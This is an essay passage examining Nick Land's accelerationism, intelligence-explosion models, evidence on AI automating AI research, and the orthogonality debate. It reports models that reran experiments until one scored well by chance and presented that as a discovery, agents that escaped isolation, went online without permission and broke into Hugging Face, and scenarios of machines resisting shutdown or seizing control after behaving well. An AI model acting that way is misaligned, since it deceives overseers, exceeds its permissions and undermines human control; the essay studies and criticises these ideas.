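
dA/dt = cA^p

The left side is the speed at which capability rises. The constant *c* sets the initial pace, and the exponent *p* sets how strongly current capability affects further growth. If *p* is below 1, doubling the capability less than doubles the speed, so capability keeps growing but by a smaller percentage each year. If *p* is exactly 1, the percentage stays the same and growth is exponential, like compound interest. If *p* is above 1, the percentage keeps rising, and the equation gives an infinite *A* at a definite date.

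Suppose *A* starts at 1 and *c* is 0.1 per year, so capability at first grows by 10 per cent a year in every case.

| Years elapsed | A if p = 0.5 | A if p = 1 | A if p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

After ten years, the figure in the last column is less than twice the figures in the others. Most of the explosion happens in the final year, which is one reason people could disagree for a long time about whether it was under way.

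Nobody expects a real machine to reach infinity. Ord compares the equation to exponential growth in biology, which describes a population well until the population starts to run out of room. He lists possible ceilings on machine intelligence, such as the physical limits of silicon chips, the limits of neural networks, and a lack of training data about things nobody has written down. An explosion might stop at any of these, far short of the most intelligent mind that physics allows.

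Ord's more original point is about generation time, the time it takes to go round the loop once. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but an AI system has to finish building its successor before the successor can start work. A microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker has a similar delay, so the howl rises in steps of about a tenth of a second. Ord proves that if each trip round the loop takes at least some fixed minimum time, capability cannot become infinite by any finite date, however much each trip adds, though it can still grow faster than any exponential. Capability can become infinite by a finite date only if the trips get shorter quickly enough for their total time to stay finite.

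In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case where computing speed would become infinite in a finite time. If speed first doubles in two years and computers do the research, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and speed becomes infinite at the end of year four. Land's dates in "Meltdown" follow the same pattern, with each interval half the one before. This pattern requires every important process in the economy to keep halving the time it needs. Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Rewriting the software around an AI model may take seconds, but improving the main stage of a model's training takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines might take decades.

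He expects growth to accelerate for a time, settle into a fast but steady exponential, and then level off. Even steady growth could be fast enough to worry about. If AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

### Estimates of the exponent

Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because a company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost at once, whereas new chips need new factories. They use a standard economic model of innovation in which λ measures how much more progress comes from adding researchers, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. Once AI does all the research, research labour grows in proportion to software quality, and the exponent in the equation above becomes p = 1 + λ − β.

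Researchers usually report the ratio λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort, or *r*. (Ord uses *r* for the exponent *p*.) When *r* is above 1, so is *p*, and progress accelerates, but when *r* is below 1, progress fades.

The main estimates of *r* come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who in 2025 used historical data from three areas of AI research and found central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging their figures gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so *p* is about 1.39. Chan and colleagues start from an estimate that software improvements currently double the efficiency of AI training every 4.5 months. With *p* at 1.39, each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before, so progress would be ten times faster than today after roughly a year and a half.

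If the doublings continued on that pattern, infinitely many would fit into 19 months, so the pattern must break down soon after the point where the calculation stops. It may break down earlier, because the ninth doubling in the calculation takes about two weeks, while training a leading model can take three months or more. To keep to the pattern, developers would have to get several doublings from one training run or find most of the gains by improving models they had already trained. Chan and colleagues mention the second option as a possible way round the delay but say it is unclear how far such improvements can go.

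The estimate of *r* is also uncertain. For two of the three research areas, the range of plausible values extends below 1, which would mean no explosion. The data come from years when companies were rapidly adding computing power, which probably made software research look more productive than it was. But most estimates also ignore improvements made after a model's main training, which makes the research look less productive than it was.

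The value of λ, 1.40, is also odd. Economists normally assume that λ is no more than 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work, but at 1.40, doubling the researchers would multiply progress by about 2.6. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, *p* would be 0.99 and there would be no explosion. Ho and Whitfill's figures belong together, so changing only one doesn't give a serious estimate, but it does illustrate Ord's warning that tiny differences near the borderline decide the outcome, while measurements of intelligence are rough.

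An explosion also depends on computing power, because researchers test ideas by running experiments. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models, the limited data available suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this mixed. They conclude that an explosion is possible and serious enough to prepare for, which seems right. But the figure of a year and a half is not a forecast, because it assumes full automation, which AI research has not reached.

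### How much of the research AI can do

AI already does much of this work. Chan and colleagues report that, by Anthropic's figures, AI wrote over 80 per cent of the company's approved code by May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

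METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, then tried to find out whether this was making Anthropic's models improve faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week investigation with access to internal data and interviews with roughly 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. Depending on the analysis, the speed-up could be from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative. They saw no obvious bottleneck ahead, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*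 (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling overall progress would take much more than twice the research labour. Computing power also contributes to progress, so software discoveries would have to come two to three times as fast. Discoveries depend on experiments as well as labour, and if the two matter about equally, this takes four to nine times the labour. Ideas also become harder to find, so she guesses that AI is now multiplying Anthropic's research labour by about ten. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this investigation, thinks that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. But in her own calculation, about ten times the labour only doubles progress.

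AI does much worse when it has to conduct research from beginning to end. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours on specialised processors and asked each to invent a training method that would match a recent human one that neither had seen. Adjusted for its slowness, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until a run scored better by chance, then presented the result as a discovery. Newer models that had probably read about the human method during training did better but still fell short of it.

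Kirgis and colleagues reached a similar result in July 2026, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors graded the work and rejected both results.

Three research problems are a small sample, and AI has sometimes beaten human experts, as when it found better solutions to a problem in AI safety that Chan and colleagues cite. AI seems to do better when success is easy to check. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that most evaluations cover narrow tasks of this kind. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models for METR on a wider range of work. One task was to design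 new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

These findings are compatible with a doubling of progress at Anthropic, because people there can choose the questions and judge the answers while AI does most of the work in between. The estimates of *r*, however, describe research that no longer involves people, which nobody has yet observed. Owen and Bye add that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier, so the gap may soon close.

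### What this means for Land's forecast

Research on automated AI development bears on one step that Land's argument needs, in which machines take over the improvement of machines. This was speculation twenty years ago, but it is now partly happening, inside private companies and with private money. That fits Land's expectations better than those of critics who thought capitalism had stopped producing anything new. Later findings could also count against him. If *r* turned out to be well below 1, or if experiments always needed more computing power than companies could supply, the last stage of the process he describes would slow down instead of accelerating.

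The same research provides very little evidence about the economy as a whole. Land has no measure of teleoplexy, so nobody can estimate an exponent for it. Even for AI, Ord shows that the same progress can look exponential on one scale and linear on another, and that some popular measures could go to infinity without the machine becoming generally intelligent. For example, METR's best-known measure is the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and a system could score infinitely well on it by becoming perfectly reliable at one kind of office work.

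The exponent *p* also doesn't determine who is in control. A process with *p* at 1.39 inside a data centre that its owners can switch off would fit Good's idea of an intelligence explosion but not Land's. An incident at OpenAI, described by Chan and colleagues, is evidence that people can also lose control of AI systems without an explosion. Roughly 1,200 AI agents were supposed to work on security tests in isolation from one another. Instead, they coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. None of this required the agents to be improving themselves.

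A successful attempt to slow an explosion down would best separate the two ideas. Suppose AI research became fully automatic, progress accelerated, and governments then enforced a limit on how much more capable the systems could become each month. Good's argument would have come true. Land would have to say either that the explosion had not really started or that the limit would not hold. We could not determine which from measurements of *r*, because the answer would depend on competition between companies and states. We also could not use those measurements to decide whether anyone should want the limit to fail.

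## Whether intelligence sets its own goals

Land wants such a limit to fail because he thinks that any sufficiently intelligent mind would value intelligence itself and drop whatever goal its makers had given it. Many researchers who worry about superintelligence think it could just as well pursue something worthless. If they are right, an intelligence explosion might fill the universe with junk, and even someone with no attachment to humanity would have little reason to welcome it.

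### The orthogonality thesis

The opposing view comes from the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, who named it the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal".

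A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps achieve something else. Most people, for example, want money for what it can buy. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. He imagines an AI that wants only to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, to calculate the digits of pi for ever, or to make as many paperclips as possible. The paperclip maximiser has become the standard example. It might harm people without being hostile to them, because they could get in its way and their bodies contain material it could use. Bostrom adds that goals this simple would be easier to build into a machine than anything like human values.

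Bostrom separates intelligence from wisdom. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his own pain, except pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose an agonising operation on a Tuesday over a pinprick on a Monday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom can accept that and still call the man intelligent, because he could plan brilliantly. Bostrom treats morality the same way. Even if there are moral facts that move anyone who fully understands them, a machine could be superb at planning but lack the ability to understand them.

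Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind might not be able to hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He says in a footnote that the thesis is about what is logically possible, so it doesn't imply that anyone could easily give a superintelligence a goal of their choosing.

The thesis's other well-known advocate is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who has warned about superintelligence since the early 2000s. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* gives weak and strong forms of his version. The weak form is that arbitrarily intelligent agents can exist with any kind of goal. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be any more complicated or difficult to make than its goal requires. To support this, Yudkowsky imagines an alien who offers humanity a million dollars' worth of new wealth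 for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make many paperclips. The planning is the same whether someone wants paperclips for the money or for their own sake, so a mind that just wants paperclips should be able to plan equally well.

Much of the later argument confuses what could exist with what probably will. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people defend the modest claim that strange minds are possible, then reason as if intelligence and motives were almost unrelated. This makes hostile AI seem more likely than Bostrom's argument shows. Someone could fully accept his thesis and still think that nearly all superintelligences would want the same thing.

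### Aims that help with almost any goal

Land starts from an idea that his opponents also accept. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that an AI with a harmless goal may still do harm, because sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have certain "drives", defined as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The machine that calculates pi will reach more digits if it has more computers and better software, and if nobody turns it off. It therefore has reasons to acquire resources, improve itself and stay switched on, although its only goal is to calculate pi.

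Bostrom develops the same idea but thinks the word "drive" is misleading. Most people have good reason to fill in their tax returns, whatever else they want, but nobody has a drive to do it.

Goal-content integrity, one of the aims on Bostrom's own list, is a problem for Land. A machine whose goal is to compute digits of pi will compute fewer of them if its goal changes tomorrow, so it has a reason today to stop anyone, itself included, from changing that goal. Bostrom thinks this aim is in a sense more basic than survival, because a program can copy itself and a copy with the same goal will do the work as well as the original, but the original will not if its goal has changed.

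### Land's argument

Land replied in several short posts on Xenosystems, chiefly "Against Orthogonality", "More Thought", "Will-to-Think" and "Pythia Unbound". Together they make an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nature has produced final values only by exaggerating instrumental ones.
2. The strongest instrumental aim is to improve one's own intelligence, because this helps with all the others.
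3. Minds that work on their own intelligence for its own sake will defeat minds that serve an outside goal.
4. Therefore the most advanced minds will value intelligence itself.

Pollack's *Of Machines and Monkeys* quotes the original wording of the first premise from "Against Orthogonality": "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value." A terminal value is something wanted for its own sake, and hypertrophy is the overgrowth of an organ. For example, early humans who enjoyed exploring probably found more food. Exploring became pleasant in itself, and people now climb mountains even when they aren't looking for food. Land concludes that the Omohundro drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes", and that everything else people call a purpose is an overgrown form of one of these drives.

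In "More Thought", Land compares self-improvement to the Confucian ideal of self-cultivation and writes that "Intelligence, to become anything, has to be a value for itself." He thinks a mind that only carries out somebody else's purposes is a slave, and therefore not fully intelligent. In a 2015 lecture course, summarised in *Anthropol*, he described the "will to think" as a diagonal across Bostrom's graph, a line on which intelligence and the desire for it rise together. He also pointed out that making paperclips does nothing to make the paperclip maximiser more intelligent. An intelligence explosion needs a machine that is strongly motivated to improve itself, but the maximiser's main motive is to make paperclips.

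"Pythia Unbound" shows what Land hopes for. In it, he cheers on the machine in a scenario that one of Bostrom's Oxford colleagues had described to a journalist. Engineers build a machine that only answers questions, and they press a button to reward it for each good answer. The machine tries to get as many presses as possible. It behaves well until it is strong enough to take over, then covers much of the Earth with machinery to guard the button against every threat, from human beings to the eventual expansion of the sun.

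This is a strange case for him to cheer, because the machine is a paperclip maximiser with a button in place of the paperclips. It devotes all its brilliance to a stupid goal. His admiration makes sense only if the machine will abandon that goal once it is free.

Land expects the objection that humanity is doomed if he is right. He correctly answers that this is no reason to think he is wrong, so his premises have to be tested in another way.

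### Where values come from

Pollack, a traditionalist blogger, finds the claim about nature plausible but objects that Land cannot know there is nothing outside nature to supply a purpose. Pollack thinks only God could supply one. His other reply, which does not depend on religion, is that if nature has no purposes of its own, he is free to choose any goals he likes. He chooses the health and happiness of human societies, concerns that Land calls "monkey business".

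This second reply is hard for Land to answer. Suppose parents love their children because, over many generations, the children of loving parents were more likely to survive. A mother who learns this does not stop caring about her daughter and start caring about spreading her genes. The history explains how she came to have the value, but gives her no reason to replace it with whatever it was once useful for.

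The premise also supports a different conclusion from the one Land draws. If nature makes final values by exaggerating useful ones, it has made many, including love, jealousy, and tastes for sugar and music. Each now operates independently of the others and often against the purpose that produced it. We should then expect machines to develop various exaggerated aims, depending on what helped them during training. Land's argument requires this process to lead to one value, and nothing in the history of life suggests that it does.

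In another post, "Stupid Monsters", he uses evolution more effectively. Natural selection shaped brains for reproduction alone over hundreds of millions of years, but once a really intelligent animal evolved, it invented contraception. He takes this as evidence that nobody can bind an intelligent mind to a fixed goal. Yudkowsky uses the same fact to show how hard it will be to make AI safe, so the two men agree on this point. But while some people who escaped the goal of reproduction turned to improving their intelligence, others took up unrelated pursuits such as gardening.

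It is also unclear how far a rule about nature applies to engineering. A chess program aims to win because its programmers wanted it to, not because an instrumental drive first grew into a final goal. Land could answer that programmers are part of nature too, but in that case his premise is false, because nature can produce a final goal through a programmer who specifies it directly.

### Why usefulness is not enough

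Urbanomic's *Artificial Will*, a chapter from a book on AI, draws on Friedrich Nietzsche to defend a position close to Land's. It interprets Nietzsche's "will to power" as the pursuit of means, such as resources, creativity and greater intelligence. Since nobody can pursue any end without means, the chapter concludes that acquiring them is "the true transcendental end of intelligence", where "transcendental" refers to whatever makes willing possible. It argues that Bostrom and Negarestani overlook this because both assume that facts about what minds do cannot tell us what they ought to aim at.

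Even if we set that assumption aside, the conclusion doesn't follow. A step that every goal requires is not necessarily the final goal, just as every trip requires leaving home but leaving home is not the destination. Land makes the same mistake when he claims that wanting anything means wanting Pythia, and Negarestani replied to that claim with his example about oxygen.

Even so, a small calculation shows why the mistake seems natural. Suppose a machine's only goal is to make paperclips, and it has ten years. Its factory starts at a size of one unit. Each year it can either double the factory or make one paperclip per unit of size. If it makes paperclips every year, it ends up with 10. If it expands for nine years and makes paperclips only in the tenth, it ends up with 512. During those nine years it acquires power and makes no paperclips, so an observer could not tell it from a machine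 whose only goal is growth.

With a longer deadline, the resemblance would last longer. This partly supports Land, because a superintelligence with almost any ambitious goal might spend millions of years doing what he predicts. But the goals still differ, because the machine builds capability in order to make paperclips eventually. The difference shows as soon as it has to choose between more capability and more paperclips.

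More intelligence is not always useful, either. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life and then digests part of its brain. An agent with reliable expert advisers may not need much intelligence of its own. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions machines that aim to use as few resources as possible, or to be as unintelligent as possible. These exceptions refute the claim that every goal requires more intelligence. They weaken Land's forecast less, since Bostrom thinks that an agent with unlimited ambitions and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence would value intelligence very highly.

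The drive to preserve one's present goals is a more serious difficulty for Land. In "Against Orthogonality" he lists self-preservation, efficiency, resource acquisition and creativity as Omohundro drives but omits this one, although the summary of his 2015 lectures includes it. If the drives are the only real purposes, then one real purpose is to protect the goals one already has. A paperclip maximiser that followed all the drives would both improve its intelligence and protect its goal of making paperclips. Land has to show that the drive to improve intelligence prevails over the drive to preserve goals when the two conflict.

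### The pill

He tries to show this in "Will-to-Think" by changing a thought experiment of Yudkowsky's. In the original, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he does not want people to die and can see that he would kill some of them if he took it. Yudkowsky used the story to explain why an intelligent machine would protect its goals.

Land thinks the story is too simple to be useful. In his version, the pill would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent but might also change his values, perhaps radically. Gandhi cannot predict the changes, because only someone who has taken the pill could follow the reasoning. Land calls the desire to take the pill the will-to-think. He says Gandhi has only two options, and that the choice depends on whether there is "anything we trust above intelligence" to tell us how we should act. He thinks any answer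 except no is "self-destructively contradictory".

The argument is stronger than it may look. Suppose Gandhi refuses because he has thought about it and concluded that non-violence matters more than insight. He relied on his own thinking to reach that conclusion, so why shouldn't he trust his thinking once it has improved? If a wiser Gandhi would give up non-violence, perhaps non-violence is a mistake. Refusing to think further in case he changes his mind is like refusing to read his opponents' books. Most adults are also glad that they couldn't fix their values permanently at the age of ten, even though they would have found some of the later changes incomprehensible at that age.

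The computer engineer Wei Dai replied on LessWrong, a discussion site that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, that Gandhi obviously has more than two options. He could look for other ways to become more intelligent and pick the one least likely to corrupt his values. He could first try to work out what it means for a value to improve or go wrong. He could also study which methods of thinking tend to reach correct answers in philosophy, and postpone the pill until he knew. Wei Dai wants Gandhi to think more before doing something he may not be able to undo.

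A defender of Land can answer that the pill only dramatises what thinking does anyway. If Gandhi spends ten years on moral philosophy, his values may well change, and he cannot predict how. Each of Wei Dai's alternatives would then have the same kind of effect as the pill, but a smaller one. This is partly true, but the size of the effect matters, because someone who changes gradually can stop, talk to friends and notice that something has gone wrong. Some people also study moral philosophy for years and conclude that they should keep their values.

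Land's question about trust is also ambiguous. We trust a better chess player to tell us how to win because we both want to win, but greater intelligence would not make us trust a poisoner. In Bostrom's sense of the word, intelligence makes an agent better at getting what it wants, so whether Gandhi should trust the person who wakes up after the pill depends partly on what that person wants. Land assumes that greater intelligence also makes someone a better judge of what is worth wanting. That may be true, but the orthogonality thesis denies it, so he cannot assume it to refute the thesis.

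Gandhi can refuse the pill without contradicting himself. Suppose the good he does now counts as 1, and he thinks the pill has a 90 per cent chance of leaving him as kind as before and twice as effective, and a 10 per cent chance of turning him into a tyrant who does harm worth minus 10. The pill is then worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10, or 0.8, which is less than 1, so he should refuse it. If the chance of tyranny were 5 per cent, the pill would be worth 1.4 and he should take it. Gandhi has only his present values to use in these sums, though Land would object that those values are the very thing in question.

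The problem Land raises for other people's values also applies to his own commitment to intelligence. Suppose someone offers him a pill that will greatly increase his intelligence, with a risk that he will then stop caring about intelligence and spend the rest of his life asleep. If he refuses, he trusts his present commitment more than he trusts the more intelligent man he would become, which is what he says Gandhi must not do. If he accepts, following the will-to-think may end it.

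Land ends the essay with a different argument, that those who refuse the pill will lose whether or not they contradict themselves. Some people will take it and others will not, he says, so the question is "Who's going to win?" He adds that "only one side is able to think the problem through without subverting itself".

### What competition selects

*Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, an earlier essay on LessWrong, argues that a machine that doesn't waste resources making paperclips would eventually displace rivals that do. Suppose two machines of the same size compete for the same resources. One uses everything it has to grow and grows by 10 per cent a year, while the other diverts a little to paperclips and grows by 9 per cent. The first is about two and a half times as large after a century and more than 9,000 times as large after a thousand years. The essay compares giving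 an AI a fixed goal to balancing a pencil on its point. A skilful person can do it for a while, but eventually a breath of wind knocks the pencil over, and it never stands up again by itself.

The calculation assumes that the second machine makes paperclips during the contest. A patient machine would put everything into growth while it had rivals, like the machine that expanded its factory for nine years, so it too would grow by 10 per cent a year. Competition eliminates minds that divert resources from growth too early, whatever their goals, but it doesn't eliminate minds that have an outside goal and are willing to wait. If the contest never ended, the patient machine would never make a paperclip, and Land could fairly say that its goal no longer mattered, but if it won, it could start making them.

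*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a LessWrong essay of April 2026 by an admirer of Land, tries to close this gap. It accepts that strange minds are possible and that intelligence does not bring kindness. It denies only that a mind which reflects on itself and keeps improving will stay attached to some crude goal left over from its training. According to the essay, a machine that puts off making paperclips faces hidden difficulties. It must keep its concept of a paperclip clear while its whole understanding of physics changes, go on caring about paperclips after discovering that it does so by accident, and refuse changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. Meanwhile, it must fight competitors that have none of these burdens.

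The essay does not estimate the size of these burdens, and they could be tiny. A machine that runs a solar system presumably has room to store a description of a paperclip. Bostrom does say that an agent may discard part of its goal if storing or processing it takes more resources than that part is likely to be worth, but he has in mind parts that would hardly ever make a difference. A machine that values intelligence must also decide what counts as intelligence and revise its answer as its understanding grows, which is at least as hard as defining a paperclip. Land has looked for a measure of something similar for years without finding one.

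Human history gives the essay better support. An alien who saw the Large Hadron Collider would not guess that an animal that evolved to gather food and find mates had made it. The curiosity that led people to look into the next valley now leads them to map the oldest light in the universe. Intelligence does seem to broaden what people want, which counts against the view that goals stay exactly the same as understanding grows. But people's wants have broadened in many directions, and the essay concedes that they still enjoy dinner, flirting and Las Vegas.

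Some readers replied that nobody holds the view the essay attacks. They said the orthogonality thesis is about which minds an engineer with a deep understanding of intelligence could design, and they accepted that some goals are more likely than others to emerge from a competition. Bostrom and Yudkowsky do state the thesis that way, but people have often used it to predict what goals real AI systems will have, and the essay is right to ask for a separate argument for those predictions.

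One reader doubted that competition favours great intelligence at all, since ants are enormously successful without it. Software can copy itself with almost no effort and take useful parts from its rivals, so the winners might be vast numbers of simple, fast-changing programs. The essay's author answered that ants are not competing with us to rule the universe, and that we could change their surroundings at will if they were. That is a good answer about ants, but bacteria have so far survived everything humans have done to them.

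The essay recognises that its hardest problem is a machine that wins early. Researchers call a single power with no serious rivals a singleton. If a paperclip maximiser became one, the competition that should have eliminated it would be over. The author answers that ruling everything for ever is itself a very demanding intellectual problem, since the ruler must watch for new threats, repair itself and control its own descendants. No doubt it is, but this only gives the ruler a reason to be intelligent for the sake of its paperclips. Usefulness has again taken the place of final value. (Whether human beings could suspend the competition by agreement is a separate matter.)

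The essay lists findings that would count against its argument: increasingly capable AI models keep the exact targets of their training through large changes in how they understand the world, systems able to modify themselves protect the goals they inherited, and agents with narrow goals beat agents that pursue intelligence. These are good tests, but today's models are poorly suited to them. Companies train their models on similar texts and for similar customers, so if the most capable models shared many values, their training would be an obvious explanation. The tests need systems that revise their own aims over a long period without a company correcting them.

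### The obliqueness thesis

Goals might change with intelligence without all becoming the same. Jessica Taylor, who used to work at Yudkowsky's research institute and credits Land with inspiring many of these thoughts, defends a view of this kind in *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024). Taylor first gives Land's position a precise form that his posts lack, the "diagonality thesis", which holds that final goals tend to converge to a single point as intelligence increases. Taylor rejects both this thesis and the strong form of orthogonality, arguing that real minds do not divide neatly into beliefs that improve with thinking and goals that thinking does not change.

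People state their goals in terms of what they think exists. Suppose a machine's makers, who count whales as fish, tell it to protect all fish. The machine later learns that whales are mammals. Its instructions don't settle whether it should go on protecting whales, because its makers didn't know there was a question. A machine that knew no biology would never face this choice. The example is a problem for strong orthogonality, because learning has made the machine's goal harder to apply. It is also a problem for Land, because biology doesn't determine which answer the machine should choose, and two equally intelligent machines could choose differently.

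Taylor also observes that people who think hard about ethics often make their values more consistent. For example, they may start to treat two cases alike after finding no relevant difference between them. The philosopher Peter Singer gave up many common moral beliefs in this way. A very intelligent agent has a motive to avoid inconsistent goals, because others could exploit them by offering it a series of bad bets. But a desire for as many paperclips as possible is consistent, so the need for consistency does not rule it out.

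A more technical argument is that a difference in beliefs can have the same effect on choices as a difference in values. In the usual theory of rational choice, an agent scores an action by multiplying the probability of each possible state of the world by how good the result would be, then adding up the products. If we double the weight of some possibilities and halve the value of everything that happens in them, the products stay the same. Suppose a walker loses 1 point by carrying an umbrella and 10 by getting soaked. If the walker thinks the chance of rain is 1 in 5, the umbrella is worth 0.2 × 9 − 0.8 × 1, which is 1 point. A second walker thinks the chance is 1 in 3 but cares half as much about whatever happens in the rain, so the umbrella is worth about 0.83 points. All the second walker's scores are five-sixths of the first's, so the two will always make the same choices, and an observer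 could not tell from those choices which walker expects rain more and which fears it more.

If beliefs and values are interchangeable in this way, it would be surprising if learning affected only beliefs. Taylor counts this among the weaker arguments, and it has a gap. Outside observers may not be able to tell an agent's beliefs from its values, but an engineer could still build a machine that stores them in different places.

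Taylor gives more weight to logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. It works like a betting market among a growing number of computer programs, with a theorem prover to settle the bets. Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved, and the market may end up giving them almost any probability. Diagonality would require unlimited thinking to force agreement, and here it doesn't. The probabilities of these statements still change as the market runs, because they have to fit with its other results, and nobody can reliably tell in advance which statements they are. Taylor expects an advanced mind's values to change with thought in a similar way, without ever converging completely.

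This seems the most believable of the three positions, at least for minds that grow through learning, but it is vague. Taylor guesses "very intuitively and roughly" that values lie about 3 degrees from Land's diagonal, then admits to not knowing exactly what question this answers. A small angle can matter a great deal over a long distance, even if 3 degrees would make Land nearly right. A ship that sails 1,000 kilometres on a course 3 degrees off ends up about 52 kilometres from its destination.

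Wei Dai made a related point in a comment on Taylor's essay. He argued that if mature superintelligences don't all end up with the same values, and we could accept only some of the possible values, it matters as much as ever which kind people build. He suggested that, in practice, this puts Taylor much closer to Yudkowsky than to Land. Taylor compares the situation to a boat in a current, which nobody can steer well by ignoring the current or by giving up the rudder. Land's case for giving up the rudder requires all mature superintelligences to converge on the same values.

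### Winning and deserving to win

Even if all the premises are true and the most advanced minds will value intelligence above everything else, it doesn't follow that anyone should welcome this. Weeds usually defeat roses in an untended garden, but gardeners don't conclude that weeds are better. In "Intelligence and the Good", Land says that even a confused struggle towards greater intelligence is good, and that if it were not "we might as well all give up now". More intelligence is better if the aim is to increase intelligence, but any aim, including making paperclips, looks good when judged by its own standard.

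The 2026 LessWrong essay offers a more attractive reason: value might consist in richer thought, understanding and beauty, and the human brain is probably not the only thing that could produce them. Many people who dislike Land's politics would agree that a universe full of understanding is better than one full of paperclips, and some might think so even if it contained no humans.

The argument from competition gives no reason to expect a universe with music, friendship and curiosity about useless things but no paperclips. It holds that competition will eliminate paperclips because they use up resources without helping their maker win, but the same is true of music, friendship and idle curiosity. Competition strict enough to remove every goal except greater capability will remove all of these, while competition weak enough to let one mind keep its music will also let another keep its paperclips.

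## Democracy as a brake on technology

Land published "The Dark Enlightenment" in 2012, the year the timetable in "Meltdown" ended without a meltdown. If capitalism was a runaway process, something had to be holding it back, and Land now thought it was democracy. He connected neoreaction to accelerationism most plainly when he wrote "Neoreaction is Accelerationism with a flat tire" in a Xenosystems post, which Neon Vagabond's *Re-accelerationism* reprints.

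Land treats industrial capitalism, which he calls the speed machine, as a system with strong positive feedback. Because it has not run away, he looks for something that damps it, as an engineer would with a circuit. He posits a "decelerator" that drains off the wealth industry creates and uses it to expand, so it grows as industry does. He identifies this decelerator with democratic government and the institutions around it. His theory of technology therefore leads to a theory of government, since anyone who wants the process to run away must also want these institutions removed.

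Land therefore has to explain why democracies would waste what industry produces, why they don't correct the mistake, and why so few people notice. He took most of his answers from other writers. The answers don't depend on the essay's long passages about race.

### Spending the future

The explanation of waste comes from Hans-Hermann Hoppe, a German economist whose book *Democracy: The God That Failed* (2001) compares kings with elected rulers. In a passage that Land quotes in *The Dark Enlightenment*, Hoppe argues that a hereditary king treats the country as his property, whereas democracy puts "a temporary and interchangeable caretaker" in charge. In his account, both exploit their subjects, but the king has a reason not to ruin the country because he also owns its future value, while the caretaker can profit from it only while in office.

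If a state forest would bring in $100 million felled today and $200 million felled in eight years, a king who expects to keep it or leave it to his daughter will usually wait. A president who must win two elections in those eight years, with an even chance in each, has a one in four chance of still being in office then. Waiting is worth only $50 million to him, so he fells the forest today.

Land adds that whatever a government leaves behind goes to its opponents, who may use it to win the next election, so politicians do best to destroy what they cannot take. Economists call the preference for having things sooner "time preference", and Land thinks civilisation is the process of lowering it, as people learn to save, train and build. He thinks democracy raises it until "it's best to eat it all now".

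Voters behave no better in Land's account. His example is Greece, then in the middle of its debt crisis. Sharing a currency with Germany had let Greek governments borrow at nearly German interest rates, so they got no warning that their spending was becoming dangerous. "You decide what you do, but then vote on the consequences," he writes. Interest rates did fail as a warning, but many of the lenders who accepted them were private banks, so the market made the same mistake as the politicians.

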